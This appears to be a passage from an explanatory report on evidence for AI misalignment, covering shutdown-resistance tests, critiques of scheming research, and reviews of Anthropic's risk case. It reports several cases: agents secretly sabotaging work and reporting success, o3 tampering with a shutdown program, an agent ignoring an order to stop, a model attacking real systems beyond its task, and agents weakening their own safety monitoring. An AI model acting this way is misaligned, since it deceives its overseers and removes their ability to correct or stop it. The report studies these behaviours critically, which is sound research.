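In the clearest run, Gemini secretly made the training step do nothing and then reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions. In open interference, the agent blocks or changes the work without permission but tells the team. That is easier to correct, though the agent has still overruled the people in charge.

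These rates are rough because each is based on only 20 runs. Gemini's 55 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 34 to 74 per cent, and a model that never secretly sabotaged the work in its 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16 per cent. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, and they refined it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the results to rank models.

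GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways in different runs of another scenario. It was working on the laptop of a company founder who had taken $35,000 before closing the firm. In one run, it helped him hide the payment from investors. In another, it found stronger evidence of fraud, passed facts to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but an agent that ignores an order to stop whenever it disagrees is safe only if its judgement is good.

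### Will a model let people switch it off?

According to the off-switch argument, a capable system will protect its ability to finish a task. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this. They gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model had enough access to tamper with the shutdown program.

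OpenAI's o3 blocked the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7, which is still a high failure rate for an off switch.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and a colleague at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because a model that has to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown can't always do both. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering altogether. This suggests that the models had resolved conflicting instructions wrongly, and it doesn't support the idea that they have a drive to survive.

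Palisade's larger study ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that ambiguity explained only part of the behaviour. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models still did, in the worst case 97 per cent of the time. The rate differed greatly between models and also depended on the wording and position of the instruction. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user.

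A settled aim of staying switched on probably would not vary so much with the position of a sentence. Still, engineers want an off switch that works however someone phrases the task.

### The comparison with talking chimpanzees

The best-known criticism of such experiments came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which later ran the 43 tests of Mythos 5. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

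Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and used it on the model's behalf.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise studies for missing or weak controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models gave more wrong answers. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. In a study of chess, o3 tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might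 just have been bad ones.

They object that the shutdown tests may seem frightening because of the story around them. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between the two, nobody would see a risk of human extinction. They argue that a model wavering between "finish the problems" and "shut down" may be doing the same thing.

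They are equally wary of words such as "pretending" and "willing", which suggest human beliefs and desires. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

Researchers who run these experiments can reasonably reply that an existence proof can be useful even if nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs, because developers can then look for it. Capabilities also grow much faster in AI than in apes, so a study with every possible control may come out after its models are obsolete. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes fails on this point, but think that the field puts too much weight on speed. They want better methods partly because they worry about the risk themselves, and a discredited result could damage the whole field.

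A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the blackmail study was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a reasonable aim, but a demonstration chosen for its effect can't provide an unbiased estimate of how common the behaviour is.

Work from 2026 addresses part of the criticism. Lynch and colleagues report how often each behaviour occurred and publish all their transcripts. In its September assessment, Anthropic compared altered versions of the same session with an unaltered baseline. It also admitted that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely on what Claude had written. The complaint about fictional stories does not apply to the incidents, because intruders really did enter outside organisations' systems, but the incidents do not establish why the models behaved as they did.

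### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A model that carries on when it should stop may be confused about its situation, too persistent with its task, or playing a part that the scenario suggests. Safety researchers most fear that it has a goal and maintains it against people's attempts at correction. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
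|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The model stops as the evidence about its situation improves | It acknowledges the facts and carries on |
| Over-persistence | A clear reminder stops it, but the effect fades as it works | It does similar harm in tasks where this brings no progress |
| Role-play | A dull story with the same conflict removes the behaviour | The behaviour is just as common in dull or real settings |
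| A goal held against correction | After a clear order to stop, it finds another route to the same end, across many unrelated tasks | A clear order stops it |

Anthropic's experiments on the Mythos 5 incident test several of these predictions. Researchers re-ran the model from just before it committed to publishing the software, adding evidence that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of re-runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of them, roughly as often as before, so confusion alone cannot explain its behaviour.

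The researchers then inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when it had taken one further turn since, and in 40 per cent after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. These results strongly support over-persistence, though the re-runs began in the middle of a session that already contained bad behaviour, and the model may partly have been continuing that pattern.

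The model's behaviour fits less well with the fear that a system would hold to its goal despite correction. When the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route. In 22 per cent of re-runs, it instead looked for a simulated way to publish the software, which was at least an attempt to avoid real targets.

Role-play is harder to rule out. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in such tests about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement on the real internet, so a model's claim that its environment is simulated provides little reassurance. Gemini's sabotage doesn't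 rule out role-play either. Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

Concealment can help an agent complete its assigned task, so it doesn't prove that the agent has a hidden goal. An agent that hides a forbidden shortcut is more likely to get credit for the result, so training can reward hiding just as it rewarded translation systems for answering in the wrong language. In October, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but could not satisfactorily explain it.

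To show that a model keeps a goal despite correction, researchers would need to give it a clear order that obviously takes priority, ensure that disobeying would not help the assigned task, and vary the scenario. If the model still worked towards the same end, innocent explanations would be very implausible. Gemini came closest when it secretly overruled a final decision. Lynch and colleagues saw similar sabotage from it in other settings, including one in which the agent faced shutdown, but these too were simulations built to look for such failures. The evidence so far suggests mainly that systems pursue their tasks too hard and interpret the facts to suit. This behaviour is milder than what researchers feared most, but much closer to Russell's coffee-fetching machine than anything a machine translation system has done.

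### Why METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misalignment in the models it had by mid-July was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It reasons that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment that did exist.

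METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly for the first of these reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

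A rough formula helps to explain why the reason matters:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

The second probability is conditional on the model being misaligned, and the third on it also being capable enough. With invented values of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5, the risk is 0.001. If the model becomes more capable and the second value rises to 0.3, the risk becomes 0.03, thirty times as high, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse.

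A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low and given much the same reason, the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Since then, the length of the tasks that agents can complete has risen severalfold, and companies are working hard to raise it further. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

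Growing capability also makes the other two probabilities harder to estimate. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test, so good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its models may already recognise tests more often than it thinks. Its pre-release testing did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and one of its newer monitors would have missed that incident. For models capable of causing a catastrophe, Anthropic would need good evidence that they won't try or that its safeguards would stop them. In October, METR was not willing to rely mainly on either.
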